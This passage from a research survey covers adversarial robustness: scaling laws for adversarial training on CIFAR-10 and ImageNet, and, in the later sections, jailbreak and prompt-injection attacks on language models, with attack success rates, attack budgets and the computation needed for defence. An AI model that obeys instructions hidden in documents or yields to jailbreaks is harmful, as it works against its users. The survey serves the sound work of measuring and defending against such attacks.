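| 200,000 | 106 | 56.3% |

They attribute the drop at 500,000 added pictures to pictures that belong to none of the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues added the same number from the same collection and gained seven points, perhaps because the classifier they used to select pictures had an eleventh class for unsuitable ones. This explanation is only a guess, because the two groups also used different training methods and networks.

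The table also shows that network size can limit robustness once there is enough data. With the larger training sets, Uesato and colleagues found that robust accuracy was low even on the training images, so the networks were no longer overfitting. At 200,000 added images, making the network three times as deep gained 2.9 points, whereas adding the images had gained only 0.8 points.

The measured gain from data also depends on the attack. Under a weaker attack, the 200,000 images seemed to add 5.1 points instead of 0.8 to the 34-layer network. Since 2020, most researchers have used AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, to make robust accuracies easier to compare. The percentages from 2019 are not directly comparable with later ones.

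### Generated images

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, trained generators on only the original training images and added the output to the training set. Unlike extra photographs, the generated images contained no new information about what cats and lorries look like. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 reached 66.1%, nine points above the previous best without outside data. On CIFAR-100 it rose by 3.3 points, to 33.5%. These networks were more robust than most earlier ones trained with additional real photographs.

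In 2023, Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a newer generator, again without outside images. The record set in 2024 also relied on generated images.

The gain from generated images is puzzling, because a generator's output depends only on the 50,000 training images, the assumptions its designers built in, and random numbers. Training the generator, drawing images from it and adversarially training a classifier on them can therefore be treated as one long algorithm whose input is the 50,000 original images. That algorithm reaches about 70% robust accuracy, so 50,000 images are enough for that level. This means the networks that stopped at 46% or 57% were limited by their training rather than by the amount of data.

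In the Gaussian model, by contrast, a learner gains nothing by fitting a Gaussian to its n examples and drawing a million new points from it, because the average of the new points is almost exactly the average of the original n. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to every algorithm, including those that generate data. If adversarially trained networks had already reached a limit of this kind on CIFAR-10, no generator trained on the same images could have helped.

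Generated images could help in at least two ways. A generator's design may contain assumptions that suit photographs, and these could replace some training examples, as fixed thresholding filters did on MNIST. The images may also make memorising harder, because the network has to keep its answer steady at many more points. Gowal and colleagues found that even unrealistic random images, drawn from a Gaussian distribution, can improve robustness. Such images contain little information about how objects look, so at least part of the benefit probably comes from making memorising harder.

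*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) supports the same reading. Researchers had tried to improve adversarial training by altering existing images, for example by masking parts of them, with little success. The paper found that such alterations significantly improve robustness when combined with weight averaging, which keeps an average of the network's parameters over the course of training. This method also needs no new photographs.

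These results do not show that CIFAR-10 has enough images for complete robustness. Gowal and colleagues report that generated images greatly reduced the gap to networks trained with additional real photographs, but did not remove it. Real photographs apparently contain something that the generators could not supply. Wang and colleagues' network still misclassified 30% of test images under attack, and nobody knows how many of those a better algorithm could classify correctly using the same 50,000 training images.

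### Simple models in which more data hurts

In some models, more training data makes an adversarially trained classifier worse. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) measured the difference in loss between adversarially trained and ordinary linear classifiers on unmodified test data. If the attacker can move each coordinate by more than the signal in that coordinate, the difference keeps growing as the training set grows. If the attacker is weaker, the difference grows at first and eventually shrinks.

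To see why, suppose a single coordinate averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with noise of standard deviation 2, and the attacker can move it by 1.5. The loss falls as the score for the correct class rises, and the weight must lie between −1 and 1. The rule with the lowest worst-case loss on the training set then gives the coordinate full weight if its measured average is more than 1.5 from zero, and otherwise ignores it. With four examples, noise often pushes the measured average past 1.5, and the average weight is about 0.30. It falls to 0.16 with 16 examples and 0.006 with 100.

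The rule therefore gets worse on ordinary inputs as it sees more data. But it should ignore this coordinate, because the attacker can reverse it. The average score under attack, which adversarial training aims to improve, rises from −0.17 with four examples to almost zero with 100.

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) studied the robust rule's loss by itself, again on unmodified data, in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*. They also found that a strong attacker makes the loss rise with more data. In a middle case, where the attacker is slightly weaker than the signal, the loss falls, rises and falls again as the data grow.

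The middle case seems to be a mistake. Ignoring a coordinate whose measured average is below the attacker's limit minimises the worst-case loss, and under that rule the loss on ordinary data only falls in this case. The rise appears if the rule instead gives such a coordinate full weight with the wrong sign. The limit that Chen and colleagues state for a strong attacker also fits this incorrect rule, since it is twice the correct limit. Their broader conclusion, that the difference can grow with more data, holds for the correct rule too.

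Min and colleagues also give a two-dimensional example in which more data always hurts under a strong attack. The classifier starts with the correct boundary because its tie-breaking rule selects a flat line at zero. Each training example then pushes the boundary away from itself, and if the attack radius is large enough, the boundary moves past the other class.

These results suggest that more data may not restore the standard accuracy lost in adversarial training. They don't contradict the experiments on photographs, because they don't include measurements of accuracy under attack. In Carmon and colleagues' experiments, extra photographs raised both standard and robust accuracy.

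### A comparison of 36 pretrained models

The largest training sets in this area are far bigger than those in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 existing vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered ImageNet test pictures in six ways:

- Random changes of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness.
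- Partly transparent circles and other simple shapes laid over the picture.
- A second, more flexible family of such masks, with varying numbers of polygons.
- Objects cut out and placed on black or noisy backgrounds.
- Noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage, at five strengths.
- Paintings, sketches and other artistic versions of the objects, in place of photographs.

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified pictures that a model gets wrong after the change. Zimmerli and colleagues estimated it from the drop in accuracy for the artistic versions, which have no matching originals. Averaged over the six tests, the rate fell by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters.

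These two figures overlap, because the larger models had usually trained on more images. The correlation between the two sizes, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.59. A fit that looks at data alone therefore gives data some of the credit for model size. Fitting both together gave:

$$\text{attack success rate (\%)} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

By this formula, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images lowers the attack success rate by only two points, whereas the fit to data alone implies a drop of more than 13 points.

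But the combined fit may underestimate the effect of data, because the models' training images differ in quality as well as number. Models trained on images collected automatically from the web were about seven points worse than others trained on the same number of images. Within each of these two groups, a tenfold increase in images added 4.4 points, though this estimate again doesn't account for model size.

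Comparing models of the same design avoids that problem. One design was trained on 400 million images and then, in a separate version, on 2.5 billion images chosen by the same method. The attack success rates were 27.1% and 24.3%, a drop of about 3.5 points per tenfold increase in data. For another design, increasing the training set from 1.2 million to 14 million images reduced the rate from 25.4% to 20.1%, or about five points per tenfold increase. Two pairs are not much evidence, but both suggest a larger effect than 0.46 points.

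The choice of images can matter more than their number. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and had an attack success rate of 10.3%. The best models trained on 22 billion images, about 155 times as many, came close to that rate but did not beat it.

Training on suitably altered images can also substitute for much more data. Zimmerli and colleagues started with a small network trained on 1.2 million images, then trained it further on the same images with a geometric mask added to half of them. On a ten-class test with a different and much more opaque mask, its accuracy rose from 26% to 87%, about the same as that of a DINOv2 model trained on more than 100 times as many images. The improvement didn't carry over well to masks in new colours.

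These results are weak evidence about attacks at a radius of 8/255. The six tests are black-box tests, which don't use a model's parameters or gradients. The tester applies a fixed kind of change and doesn't search for the worst one for each picture. Many of the changes are also large and obvious, with no limit on their ℓ∞ norm. The tests measure how often a model fails under typical changes of these kinds. This failure rate can give a completely different picture from robust accuracy, since a network may handle almost every random change and still have a gradient for an attacker to follow. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work, so the rates of 3.2 and 13.4 points don't predict how worst-case robustness grows with data or model size.

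## Scaling laws for adversarial training on images

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of training runs, that predicts the loss or accuracy of larger runs. Zimmerli and colleagues fitted theirs to black-box tests. Measuring how worst-case robustness grows with scale takes many adversarial training runs, each of which requires a lot of computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues carried out more than 200 such runs on CIFAR-10, at the usual radius of 8/255, for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024).

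### The training runs and the formula

The main experiment used eight WideResNets, a standard design for image classification, with between 6 million and 316 million parameters. The training images came from generators, which let the researchers choose how many to use and had already raised the CIFAR-10 record. The networks trained on between 5 million and 100 million images and saw nearly all of them only once.

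With p parameters and n images, the fitted loss on the test set is:

$$L = \frac{A}{p^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{n^{\beta}} + E$$

For generated images as good as real ones, the fitted values are A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. The first term is the loss from limited network size, and a network ten times larger reduces it by 42%. The second is the loss from a limited number of images, and ten times as many images reduce it by 41%. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images.

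The loss here is the one TRADES uses, so E is not an error rate. To convert losses into accuracies, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their runs:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

A loss of 0.48 corresponds to a robust accuracy of 89.8%, so they predict that robustness levels off near 90%. These accuracies are for a 40-step PGD attack, and AutoAttack usually gives about one percentage point less.

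### How image quality enters

Bartoldson and colleagues obtained seven levels of image quality from three kinds of generator, running one of them with five different numbers of steps. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of an image network's representations of generated and real images. Lower scores are better, and zero means that the statistics match exactly. The generators' scores ranged from 35.54 to 1.65.

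In the formula, quality changes two of the constants. If q is the FID, they become:

$$E' = 0.48\,(1+q)^{0.16} \qquad\qquad B' = 9.89\,(1+q)^{-0.28}$$

Worse images raise E′, the loss that remains at infinite scale, and lower B′, which sets the size of the part that more images can remove. For the best generator, E′ is 0.56 and B′ is 7.5. These values put the plateau at about 84%, so the figure of 90% applies only to perfect images, which no generator yet produces.

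The researchers fitted the main constants to runs with the best generator and the two quality exponents to runs with three others. The formula then predicted the losses for two held-out generators. It failed for the worst generator, which needed a more complicated formula.

An FID of zero is also a questionable stand-in for unlimited real photographs, because a generator that only copied real photographs would have a very low FID without producing any new examples.

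### Why each training step costs so much

Ordinary training needs about as much computation per image as three forward passes, meaning three runs of the network on that image. One is the forward pass itself, and computing the gradients costs about as much as two more. The adversarial training in this study needs 27:

1. Ten attack steps cost 20 passes. Each step runs the network forwards once and then computes a gradient with respect to the image alone, which costs about the same again.
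2. The attack also needs the network's answer on the original image, which costs one pass.
3. The parameter update costs six passes, because TRADES runs the network on both the original and the attacked image and computes gradients through both.

Each step therefore takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, and training takes about 7,822 operations per parameter per image. The usual estimate for language models is 6 per parameter per token (a word or part of a word). Most of the difference comes from the architecture rather than the attacks, because WideResNets reuse each weight at many positions in the image. A single forward pass takes about 290 operations per parameter, compared with two for a language model.

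### Dividing the computation between size and data

Since α and β are nearly equal, the best way to use more computation is to increase network size and data at about the same rate. With 100 times the computation, both should grow roughly tenfold. With the worst images, the best choice shifts strongly towards larger networks.

By this standard, the network that set the 2023 record of 70.69%, which had 267 million parameters, was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters on more images, using the same amount of computation, and reached 71.59% under AutoAttack. They then trained a network with 366 million parameters on 500 million images, 300 million of them distinct, and mixed in the original CIFAR-10 pictures. It had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a standard accuracy of 93.68%.

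The formula gives a rough breakdown of the errors this network still makes. With the quality of the best generator, it predicts a robust accuracy of 73.7%, which is within about a point of the real result. The missing 26.3 points divide as follows:

| Source of error | Loss | Points of robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Limited network size | 0.059 | 4.4 |
| Limited number of images | 0.075 | 5.6 |
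| Imperfect images (E′ − E) | 0.081 | 6.1 |
| Errors left at the 90% plateau | | 10.2 |

No single shortage dominates. The first three rows together account for about 16 points, and the data rows account for more than the size row. The 4.4 points in the size row are what adversarial training would gain from larger WideResNets, not a measure of the theoretical minimum size of a robust network.

The breakdown also assumes that network size and data act independently. Small networks trained on many good images did worse than the formula predicts, so the two interact. The researchers left most of those runs out of the fit, but including them changed the constants very little.

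### A billion times more computation

The record network took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations to train. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people would take roughly 10³⁰, even with unlimited perfect images. That is about 700 million times as much. The formula explains why the number is so large. If each increase in computation goes equally to size and data, ten times the computation removes only about 24% of the loss above the plateau:

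| Training computation (operations) | Robust accuracy, best existing generator | Robust accuracy, perfect images |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 73% | 78% |
| 10²³ | 78% | 83% |
| 10²⁵ | 80% | 86% |
| 10²⁷ | 82% | 87% |
| 10³⁰ | 83% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 90% |

At 10³⁰ operations, the best network for perfect images would have about 3 trillion parameters and train on about 45 trillion images, each 32 pixels wide.

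The researchers estimate that 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024 would need 3,000 years for this. A million such chips would need 75 years. In one year, those million chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations, probably more than any company used for a single training run in 2026, though AI companies rarely publish how much computation their largest models take. The language model Llama 7B took about 4 × 10²² operations to train in 2023, nearly 30 times as many as the record CIFAR-10 network.

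The estimate of 10³⁰ operations is much less certain than it looks, because the curve is almost flat there. With the published constants and perfect images, the formula reaches 87% at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, 88% at about 10²⁸ and 89% at about 10³¹, and it never reaches 90%. An error of one percentage point in the target or the plateau changes the estimate by a factor of a hundred or more.

### Pictures that also fool people

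AutoAttack made the record network misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Bartoldson and colleagues showed these attacked images to three people, who had no time limit, chose one of the ten classes for each image and rated their confidence as low or high. The same people then classified the original versions. GPT-4 served as a fourth rater for the attacked images.

On average, people got about 64% of the images on which the attack succeeded right, and GPT-4 got 44%. The estimate of 90.46% for human accuracy comes from adding the 7,371 images on which the attack failed and assuming people would get all of those right.

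The study counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. About 39% of the invalid images were deceptive, meaning that most raters made the same mistake as the network. In one, a horse had come to look like a dog. The other invalid images had become too unclear to recognise.

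All three raters belonged to the research team, knew CIFAR-10 well and knew that the pictures were altered, so this is weak evidence about people in general. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the unaltered originals, so perhaps a third of the estimated 9.5% human error comes from tiny, unclear photographs rather than the attack.

Without the 727 invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. This correction somewhat favours the network, because the raters saw only images that it got wrong, so every image they removed had counted against it. Nobody checked whether the other 7,371 attacked images still matched their labels.

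### What the plateau measures

Benchmarks keep the original label after an attack, which assumes that a change of 8/255 never alters the true label. Some of the ten points above the plateau may come from images where this assumption fails and a correct answer is counted as an error. No amount of data, computation or network size could recover those points.

The close match between the plateau of 89.8% and the human estimate of 90.46% fits this explanation, but is probably partly luck. The human figure depends on which network the attacker used, because attacks on more robust networks tend to fool people more. People might do worse on images made to fool a network with 85% robust accuracy than they did on these images. The plateau also depends on the formula, and is about 87% (E = 0.52) in the more complicated one that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to all seven generators.

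The attacks used in training can also produce invalid images. In one example the researchers give, a ten-step training attack turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog, while the label remained "horse". Adversarial training may therefore teach networks some wrong labels. If so, part of E comes from the training method, and a method that avoided such images might reach a higher plateau.

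The study shows that people can't get a perfect score on this benchmark as it stands, so 100% is the wrong target. It doesn't explain the gap between the record of about 74% and the human estimate of about 90%, because people can still recognise most of the images in that gap.

### An earlier fit with less data

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, reached a similar conclusion from 320 CIFAR-10 networks. They varied network size, the training loss, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether the training set included a million generated images. They then took the best AutoAttack accuracy at each level of computation and fitted:

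$$\text{accuracy} = C \times (\text{computation})^{0.01}$$

This law predicts that ten times the computation would raise robust accuracy from 60% to only 61.4%. Bartoldson and colleagues' law predicts a gain of about 2.5 points when computation increases tenfold from 10²¹ operations and the networks train on the best existing images. The difference may come partly from data, since the 2023 networks had at most a million generated images. Debenedetti and colleagues found that accuracy rose faster with computation when they used generated images.

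The exponent is too imprecise for long-range predictions. Raising accuracy from 60% to 90% would take about 10¹⁸ times the computation if the exponent is exactly 0.01. Exponents of 0.014 and 0.006 both round to 0.01, but they give factors of about 10¹³ and 10²⁹. The formula also has no upper limit, so with enough computation it would predict accuracies above 100%.

Debenedetti and colleagues could not replicate a training run for which Gowal and colleagues had reported 63.58%. They followed the published description and code and checked their work carefully, but got 59.92%. According to their scaling law, closing that gap with computation alone would take nearly 400 times as much. Unidentified details of the training procedure evidently had a larger effect than a hundredfold increase in computation would.

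### Larger photographs and real data

Results on ImageNet, where the usual attack radius is 4/255, are more encouraging. In 2023, the best networks reached 59.6% accuracy under AutoAttack with about 200 million parameters. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found that minor changes to the network's design and training scheme had a significant effect on robustness. The most notable change was to the first layers, which turn the image into the network's internal representation.

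Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, then trained networks with up to a billion parameters on more than a billion images. They reduced the computation needed with a two-stage method called AdvXL. The first stage, which makes up most of the training, uses shrunken images and attacks of one or two steps. The short second stage uses full-sized images and three-step attacks. They estimate that the largest run would otherwise have needed about 20 times as much computation.

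Web photographs have captions but no class labels, so the network learned to match each attacked picture to its caption. The table shows how accuracy changed as the networks and training sets grew, with robustness measured by 20 steps of PGD. Base, Large and Huge are three sizes of vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches.

| Network | Training images available | Computation (10¹⁹ operations) | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
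|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.3 million | 0.5 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Large | 1.3 million | 1.7 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| Huge | 1.3 million | 5.7 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| Large | 13 million | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| Large | 13 million, longer training | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| Huge | 13 million, longer training | 8.1 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| Large | 400 million | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Huge | Over 1 billion | 38.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

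Moving from the Large network to the Huge one added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy with 1.3 million images, but 2.2 points with 13 million images and longer training. Switching to the bigger, more varied collection raised the Large network's robust accuracy by 1.4 points with nothing else changed, including the number of training steps. Both results support the CIFAR-10 finding that network size and data need to grow together.

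From the first row of the table to the last, robust accuracy rose by about eight points for each tenfold increase in computation, much faster than on CIFAR-10. Some of this gain reflects better overall recognition, since standard accuracy also rose by ten points. But the networks in the table also became more resistant to attack. The attack succeeded on about 28% of the pictures that the smallest network had classified correctly, and on about 18% for the largest.

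The largest AdvXL network, with a billion parameters, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. It also resisted types of attack that were not used in its training. Its accuracy was 70.4% against changes limited by their Euclidean length, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier network trained in the same way.

Wang and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau in their ImageNet runs. This doesn't contradict the CIFAR-10 law, because the attack radius is half as large, the largest training sets consist of new photographs instead of generated ones, and a few runs with different settings can't reveal a distant limit. The runs do suggest that adversarial training doesn't always progress as slowly as it does on CIFAR-10. A plausible reason for the slow progress there is that CIFAR-10 networks have been trained on only 50,000 real pictures and the images that generators derive from them.

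### The records in late 2026

Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 network apparently still holds the CIFAR-10 record. In April 2026, RobustBench, the leaderboard most researchers use, listed it first at 73.71% and Mądry and colleagues' network at 44.04%.

AutoAttack can overestimate robustness, as it did for MeanSparse, the network in second place. MeanSparse adds an operation to the 2024 network that suppresses small variations in its internal values. AutoAttack measures its accuracy as 75.28%, but a stronger attack designed around the added operation reduced it to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks networks by AutoAttack alone, so it puts MeanSparse first. Bunzel also noted in July that the newest network on the leaderboard dated from 2024.

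*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports 76.4% for the 2024 network with a new final classification step, compared with 74.1% for the original network under the same attacks. The new step makes abrupt choices that gradient attacks handle badly, so Wang designed an attack procedure for it. Given what happened to MeanSparse, other people need to test this result before it counts as a record.

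*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figure on ImageNet, 71.54%, using generated images. That is only half a point above AdvXL. The leaderboard's ImageNet list includes neither result, and its top entry, according to Bunzel's survey, has 62.12%.

Results on CIFAR-10 have gone two years without a confirmed improvement. The scaling law would predict this if nobody changed the method or used far more computation, but researchers may also have lost interest in the benchmark. It is also unclear how much the existing scores mean. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) asks whether generated training images resemble the test images so closely that they give networks a hidden advantage.

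### What a fitted law can show

The CIFAR-10 law describes one family of networks trained in one way. It is useful for planning, as the smaller network that beat the 2023 record shows. But we can't infer from it whether the task is intrinsically hard or the training method is inefficient, because either would produce a curve that rises slowly and flattens.

The scaling law also doesn't test the hardness theorems, which concern how computation grows with the input dimension d. The law holds d fixed at 3,072, and none of these studies measured how the computation needed to reach a given robust accuracy grows with image size.

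Generated pictures add little information to the 50,000 photographs that their generators learned from. The benefit of a larger n in the data term therefore shows how well adversarial training uses a large supply of varied pictures, not how many photographs a learner with unlimited computation would need.

Another problem is how far the formula is extrapolated. It is based on runs of about 2 × 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10²⁰ operations, a range of three orders of magnitude, and the prediction for 10³⁰ operations is more than nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest run. The record network was a successful test of the law, but it used only about six times as much computation as that run.

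Bartoldson and colleagues also tried a simpler fit to the best loss at each level of computation, which assumes no plateau. For one of their better generators, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations. The main formula predicts 0.61, with a lower limit of 0.56 for images from that generator. The two predicted losses correspond to accuracies of about 88% and 80%. Both fits describe the existing runs reasonably well, so the evidence for a plateau depends partly on the choice of a formula that assumes one.

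Changes of method, such as training on generated images and AdvXL, have already shifted these scaling curves. The forecast of 10³⁰ operations is a good reason not to rely on scaling the 2024 method, but it is weak evidence of how much computation a better method would need.

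## Scaling evidence from language models and Go programs

The adversarial training runs on CIFAR-10 suggest that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, but they cover one type of network and one dataset of tiny images. Language models allow a different test, because developers have released the same design in sizes that differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Programs that play the board game Go are also useful because they never run out of training data, which they generate by playing against themselves.

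### Attack success and attack budgets

Text has no natural counterpart to the radius ε. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while adding a string of nonsense at the end may not affect it. Researchers usually specify which part of the input the attacker controls and how much effort the attacker may use (the attack budget). They then report the attack success rate, again counting only inputs the model handled correctly before the attack. A classifier with a standard accuracy of 98% and an attack success rate of 10% has a robust accuracy of about 88%.

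Many attacks target what a language model writes rather than how it classifies. A jailbreak gets the model to answer a harmful request it should refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in a web page or document so that a model reading it follows them instead of its user's. Another model usually judges whether an attack succeeded, which adds some error.

Attack success rates depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong injections succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 would succeed 99% of the time, so some scenarios are probably much harder to attack than others. Success rates also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never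 succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts, but succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards.

Counting attempts also treats cheap and expensive ones alike. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured budgets in computation instead. They tried three kinds of jailbreak on Qwen2.5, a family of open models, and recorded how many trillion operations it took to succeed on half of the requests:

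| Attack | Cost, 0.5 billion parameters | Cost, 7 billion parameters | Success within ten steps, 0.5 billion | Success within ten steps, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided by the model's gradients | 20 | 400 | 99% | 73% |
| Requests rewritten by another model | 16 | 39 | 99% | 97% |
| Stock disguises for the request | 8 | 23 | 99% | 94% |

The gradient attack took 20 times as much computation on the larger model. That model is about 15 times the size, and each step of the attack runs it more than a hundred times, so most of the increase comes from running a larger model rather than from greater resistance. The computation for the other two attacks rose less, probably because much of it goes to the model that judges the answers, which stayed the same size. Success rates within ten steps are better evidence about resistance, and they were clearly lower on the larger model only for the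 gradient attack.

Training can affect a model's vulnerability more than its size does. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested one 8-billion-parameter model at successive stages of training. Stock disguises succeeded within ten attempts on every request before the model was trained to follow instructions, on 50% of requests after the first stage of that training, and on 90% after the last. Comparing models of different sizes is therefore informative only if they were trained similarly.

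### Model size with and without adversarial training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024; updated 2025) made such a comparison. It used ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. All the Pythia models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text.

The researchers turned these models into classifiers by training each one on 20,000 labelled examples of a task. There were six tasks:

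- Decide whether an email is spam.
- Decide whether a film review is positive.
- Pick the more helpful of two replies.
- Pick the less harmful of two replies.
- Check whether two passwords match.
- Check whether one word is longer than another.

Classification requires no judge and allows a fair comparison with very small models. The smallest Pythia model classified 98% of the emails correctly, and the largest 99%. All three attacks added a short string to the input. One chose the string at random, and the other two searched for a string that raised the classifier's loss.

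Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the gradient-guided attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, its success rate rose as model size increased from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Size made no difference in comparing word lengths. The Qwen2.5 results were also mixed.

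Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially, in rounds. In each round they attacked 200 training examples, added the attacked versions to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the original data. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size.

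Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But they needed more computation overall, because attacking and training on each example takes more computation with a larger model. A larger network can therefore make up for a smaller training set here. Like the CIFAR-10 scaling law, this result describes one training method, not the sample complexity of the task.

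The models kept some of their robustness when the attack changed. Training against the gradient-guided attack also protected models of every size against the weaker search attack. When the attacker's string moved from the end of the input to 90% of the way through, the large models stayed mostly robust, while the small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the string moved to the beginning, no model was reliably robust. So even the large models learned to resist a particular kind of attack more than to ignore irrelevant text in general.

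Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs to keep the success rate on spam at 2% as the defender uses more computation for adversarial training. At every model size they studied, when the defender doubled its computation, the attacker could maintain that rate by less than doubling its own. The attacker has the advantage in this sense, although the defender trains each model once, while this attacker has to repeat the computation for every input. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. If the trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more computation than defending it, but models that large are beyond the range of the data.

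### What it costs to defend a larger model

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used the published data from these runs to estimate how the resources needed for defence grow with size. Canale registered the method and decision rule before looking at any outcome, which guards against choosing an analysis to suit the result.

The main analysis covers the spam task and eight Pythia models with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, each trained twice. The cost of defence is all the computation spent on adversarial training, including the search for attacks, until the attack success rate is at most 10%. The rate had to stay there at the next measurement, and standard accuracy had to stay within two points of its starting value. All 16 runs reached the target. With p parameters, the fitted law is:

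$$\text{defence computation} \;\propto\; p^{\,0.60}$$

The 95% interval for the exponent runs from 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times larger therefore needs about 10^0.60 ≈ 4 times as much computation to defend, with an interval of 2.6 to 6 times. Pretraining, the initial training on general text, takes ten times as much computation for such a model, because every Pythia model was trained on the same amount of text. The computation needed for defence, as a share of pretraining, thus falls by about 60% with each tenfold increase in size. This share was about 0.3% for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest.

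The number of training examples needed falls with model size p as p^(−0.42), so a model ten times larger needs about 38% as many. Each example takes roughly ten times as much computation to process, so the total computation is about 3.8 times as large, close to the fitted value.

The results for three other tasks were similar:

| Task | Exponent (95% interval) | Cost of defending a model ten times larger |
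|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78) | 4.0 times |
| Film reviews | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.54) | 2.2 times |
| Matching passwords | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.55) | 2.5 times |
| Comparing word lengths | 0.49 (0.19 to 0.78) | 3.1 times |

The law fixes the attack at 128 search steps, but the attacker's computation still grows with model size because each step runs the model. An attack on a model ten times larger takes about ten times as much computation, while defence takes four times as much. This fits Howe and colleagues' finding that size gradually favours the defender, but it doesn't cover an attacker who responds by taking many more steps.

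The biggest weakness is that the training recipe changed with model size. To keep the total computation similar, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest in this analysis for only five, and the attacks used in training grew stronger over those rounds. Small models therefore spent many rounds on weak attacks, which probably inflated the computation they needed and made the exponent too low. The four smallest models shared a recipe, but the exponent for those alone is 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to support a conclusion. There is also weak evidence that the exponent rises with size (p = 0.06). If so, the law would underestimate the computation needed for models larger than those tested.

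The exponent also depends on the method. When Howe and colleagues trained models on random strings, none reduced the gradient-guided attack's success rate to the 10% target. The lowest rates were 15% to 35%, so there is no exponent to estimate. All these models are small classifiers facing the same family of attacks that they trained on. Canale makes no claim about chatbots or the largest current models.

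Within those limits, the models needed little data or computation to become robust. The smallest model trained on at most 12,000 newly attacked inputs and the largest on at most 1,000. That is very different from CIFAR-10, perhaps because these tasks are easy, the attacker controls only a short string, and pretraining had already taught the models a lot about text.

### Successive generations of commercial models

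Developers of much larger models publish some measurements, and a few are comparable across generations. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results on one prompt injection benchmark. With up to 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 5.5% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against its successor, Opus 5. The rate for OpenAI's models hardly changed, from 20.8% for GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* attributes the benchmark to the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic has since reported that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on the same benchmark.

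But newer models are not always more robust. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's score for resisting known injections fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking to 0.963 for GPT-5.5, and that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in coding tests. Longer-term comparisons are difficult because the tests change. For example, Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 5 partly on a new benchmark, so the 2026 percentages can't safely be compared with the earlier ones for Opus 4.5.

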